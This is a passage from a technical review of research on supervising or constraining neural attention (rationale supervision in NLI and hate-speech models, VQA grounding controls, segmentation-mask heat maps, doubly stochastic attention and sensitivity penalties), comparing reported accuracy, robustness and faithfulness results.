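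The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 training runs. SNLI is the dataset used for training. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a model given only the hypothesis gets wrong, and MNLI contains pairs from other genres. HANS contains pairs on which simple rules about word order and overlap fail, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool models.

| Test data | No supervision | Supervised | Change |
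|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MNLI, genres seen in MNLI training | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MNLI, other genres | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

The gains were larger on most of the shifted data than on SNLI, so supervision improved robustness as well as overall accuracy. Stacey and colleagues also ran a control that most studies lack, shuffling the target weights among the words of each sentence to keep the penalty but remove the information about which words were marked. This model did worse than the unsupervised one, scoring 89.50 percent on SNLI, 78.84 on SNLI-hard and between 71.2 and 71.5 on MNLI. The benefit therefore came from the marked words.

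However, supervision added less than one point on MNLI, and the difference between SNLI and the first MNLI test shrank only from 17.5 to 17.0 points. The attention weights changed much more. The premise and the separator after it received 23 percent of the attention without supervision and 51 percent when all twelve heads of the last layer were supervised. Supervision also raised the heads' F1 for predicting which premise words annotators had highlighted from close to 0 to 57.

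Stacey and colleagues also compared their method with a system of four models that writes its own explanations. When adapted to BERT, that system gained 1.0 point on SNLI but lost 0.9 on MNLI. A gain on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to robustness, even when it comes from human explanations.

### Mixed results on other text

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested the same idea with four small transformers on 14 versions of six text datasets. Supervising the last layer's attention raised ModernBERT's average F1 on 8 of these 14 tasks and Pythia's on 7, while BERT and GPT-Neo improved on 6 each. With only three runs per setting, chance alone would produce improvements in about half the tasks.

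One task, deciding whether a sentence contains an argument, included a change of topic. Supervision raised BERT's F1 by 14 percent on unfamiliar topics and by 1 percent on familiar ones, the pattern the robustness claim predicts. But ModernBERT gained only slightly and inconsistently on familiar topics and not at all on unfamiliar ones, and the two left-to-right models did not benefit. Kamp and colleagues compared each model with an unsupervised one, not with one trained on shuffled marks.

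*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) tests whether models that rely more on the words people find plausible are better at classifying text from another domain. Greater reliance on those words did not predict better results on the other domain, and constraining models to rely on them more made the results worse. The usual penalty was also not effective at making models rely on those words. An attention loss can therefore improve robustness without changing what the model relies on, in which case better selection does not explain the improvement.

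*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) supervised one attention head of BERT on posts in which people had marked the offensive words. As the strength of the supervision penalty rose from 0 to 100, a measure of overlap with the human marks rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while classification performance stayed roughly level.

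Eilertsen and colleagues had mixed results on faithfulness. At the strength they chose, removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for an ordinary BERT model, so the output depended on those words slightly less. Sufficiency improved, meaning that the highlighted words alone supported the answer better. The shortcut in the toxicity classifiers makes it harder to tell toxic from harmless posts that mention identity groups. The model's score on this task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, barely changed, staying between 0.711 and 0.722 at every strength. Eilertsen and colleagues did not test posts from a different source.

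Marking words also takes annotators' time. Metzner, Gao and Herrmannova (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text*, added 99,125 human-marked passages from pathology reports to the training data as extra examples, without supervising attention. The passages helped when training data were plentiful, but adding more reports helped more.

### Irrelevant marks that help as much

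Research on answering questions about images had already shown why a control matters. Models can often guess the answer from the wording of the question, and the VQA-CP dataset makes such guesses less accurate by changing how often each answer occurs between training and testing. Several methods therefore trained models to base their answers on the image regions that people consider relevant.

*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) repeats this training with other regions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one such method, HINT. VQAv2 has no comparable distribution shift.

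| Training | VQA-CP, training data | VQA-CP, test data | VQAv2, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marked regions | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Regions people marked | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |

Marking irrelevant regions helped almost as much as marking relevant ones, and so did marking random regions, even when they changed in every pass through the data. In both rows with marks, the model fitted its training data less closely and did better on shifted data but worse on unshifted data. A general regulariser has the same effects when the training data contain a misleading shortcut. Without the control, the 8-point gain would have looked like strong evidence for selection.

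*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such experiments underestimate the value of correct marks. Many questions are impossible to ground because the model's input lacks the relevant object. The marks are also noisy. On one dataset, the common matching method marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. Better marks might therefore outperform random ones, as they did for Stacey and colleagues. But this does not explain why random regions helped, so at least part of the gain on VQA-CP comes from the penalty itself, regardless of which regions are marked.

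### Segmentation masks as targets

Precise marks are now easy to get for photographs because many datasets include segmentation masks, which outline the object in each image. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses these masks to train image classifiers. "Attention" here means a heat map, not a set of softmax weights. Grad-CAM, a standard technique, computes the map from the network's internal features and how strongly the score of the correct class responds to them, so it also works for convolutional networks.

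The method adds λ(h_out − h_in) to the loss, where h_in is the average heat inside the mask and h_out is the average outside it. A map that averages 0.3 inside the mask and 0.4 outside adds 0.1λ to the loss, and one that averages 0.8 inside and 0.1 outside subtracts 0.7λ.

Hundal and colleagues trained six networks on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with a method that takes its target regions from CLIP, a general model of images and text. The overlap between heat map and mask, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together, was 34 to 81 percent with CAMAL and 2 to 13 percent with the CLIP regions.

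They then checked whether the highlighted pixels influenced the output. In one test they blanked pixels of the complete image in order of heat, and in a second they restored them to a blank image in the same order. The network's confidence fell and recovered faster with CAMAL than with the CLIP regions. The area under the confidence curve was 39 percent smaller for removal and 35 percent larger for insertion. As with deleted words, part of the effect may be the network's reaction to the damage itself.

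CAMAL was more accurate than ordinary training in 16 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, although not all of these differences were statistically significant. It was more accurate than training with the CLIP regions in only 9 of 18, so badly placed regions worked about as well as accurate ones, much as in VQA-CP. Hundal and colleagues conclude that supervision improves the quality of the attention more than it improves accuracy.

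These accuracies were all measured on the dataset the network was trained on, so the experiments do not measure robustness. The obvious test is to show the network the same animals against unfamiliar backgrounds, where one that attends to the pet should do better.

### Whether better localisation means better faithfulness

Hundal and colleagues found that localisation and faithfulness improved together. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, argue against inferring one from the other. Their example is a network that identifies three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained it with and without a penalty that makes the heat map change in the same way as the image when the image is flipped or cropped. The penalty uses no tumour masks.

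| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest pixel lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Share of heat in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Confidence as hot pixels return | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Confidence as hot pixels disappear | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Effect of removing hot regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Both localisation measures improved. Of the three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences are small compared with the variation between groups of patients. Akter and colleagues also used only one dataset, one network and one random seed.

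The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Akter and colleagues ask researchers to measure localisation and faithfulness separately, and Hundal and colleagues measured them that way. The methods also differ, because CAMAL trains directly on the masks. It moved most of the heat onto the object in many cases, whereas after the brain-scan training 82 percent of the heat was still outside the tumour. Accurate marks may well improve both localisation and faithfulness, but CAMAL's results don't show that a method tested only on localisation also improves faithfulness. The hate-speech classifier is a reason for caution, since its overlap with human marks rose enormously while one measure of faithfulness fell.

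Earlier work found that tumour type can be predicted from parts of these MRI slices outside the tumour, such as the anatomy that a particular choice of slice reveals. For pituitary tumours, the network was right more than 94 percent of the time although less than 6 percent of the heat fell on the tumour. This shortcut could fail on scans from a hospital that chose its slices differently. Neither paper tested whether better localisation protects the classifier on such scans.

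### Changing the weighting rule

Researchers can constrain how any head distributes its weight instead of marking inputs. In ordinary self-attention, the weights each position assigns sum to one, but one position can receive a large weight from all the others. Doubly stochastic attention also requires the weights each position receives to sum to one.

Sinkhorn's algorithm rescales the rows and columns of the attention matrix in turn until each sums to 1. Suppose one position gives weights of (0.9, 0.1) to two patches of an image and another gives (0.6, 0.4). The first patch receives 1.5 in total and the second 0.5. Repeated rescaling changes the weights to (0.71, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.71), so the second position now prefers the second patch. With n positions, every patch receives an average weight of 1/n, which rules out an attention sink that most positions favour.

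*Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with softmax and three others in image transformers, using images with artificial fog. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the same model's accuracy when trained and tested without fog, first for softmax and then for doubly stochastic attention.

| Dataset | Fog in testing only | Fog in training only | Fog in both |
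|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.6 → 76.4 | 91.4 → 92.0 | 92.0 → 95.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.5 → 49.0 | 75.4 → 77.7 | 80.0 → 81.9 |
| Imagenette | 81.8 → 84.3 | 90.9 → 91.0 | 94.8 → 99.9 |

When the training images were foggy, doubly stochastic attention beat the next best rule by 0.1 to 3.8 points. Its largest leads came when the test images were foggy too, so there was no distribution shift. Results were mixed with clean training images and foggy test images, the case that corresponds to an unexpected change. On CIFAR-100, doubly stochastic attention started lower, at 59.2 percent without fog against 65 for softmax, and stayed below softmax in every condition.

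Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues switched to fog after finding little variation between the rules with random noise, so their choice of fog favours finding a difference. They also tuned the number of heads and the size of the network separately for each rule, so the models differ in more than the rule. The paper's title mentions spurious correlations, but its main experiments contain none.

### Penalising sensitivity

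Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, use a training penalty that doesn't require judging which inputs are relevant. They compute an upper limit on how fast each number in an attention layer's output can change as each number in the input changes. If the limit is 2 and the input number changes by 0.1, the output number can change by at most 0.2. The penalty is the sum of these limits, so training favours attention that reacts little to small changes.

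They tested it on that kind of shift, using programs that search for synonyms or slight pixel changes that make a classifier fail. On IMDB film reviews, an ordinary BERT model's accuracy fell from 92.1 percent to between 5 and 10 percent under three such attacks. BERT trained with the penalty (ART) scored 91.9 percent on the original reviews and 73 to 85 percent under attack. The best competing method scored 84.4 percent under one attack, compared with 85.3 for ART, and was 11 to 12 points behind ART under the other two.

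The comparison with more than a dozen other defences, several of which also penalise sensitivity, is a better control than most studies in this field have. Some of the image results are harder to interpret. For one transformer on CIFAR-100, accuracy on unaltered images was 64.7 percent without the penalty and 85.7 percent with it. A penalty on sensitivity should not add 21 points on unaltered images, so the training may have differed in some other way. The stronger of the two image attacks took only two steps, and a longer search might find changes that it missed.

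In one layer of an image transformer, the sum of the limits dropped from 833 to 0.04, so the layer's output hardly responds to small changes in its input. This mechanism is nearly the opposite of sharper selection. A network can become robust to synonyms and faint noise this way without getting better at finding the inputs that matter. The repeated-token experiment of Vasudeva and colleagues showed that low sensitivity also does not protect a network when a spurious correlation stops holding.
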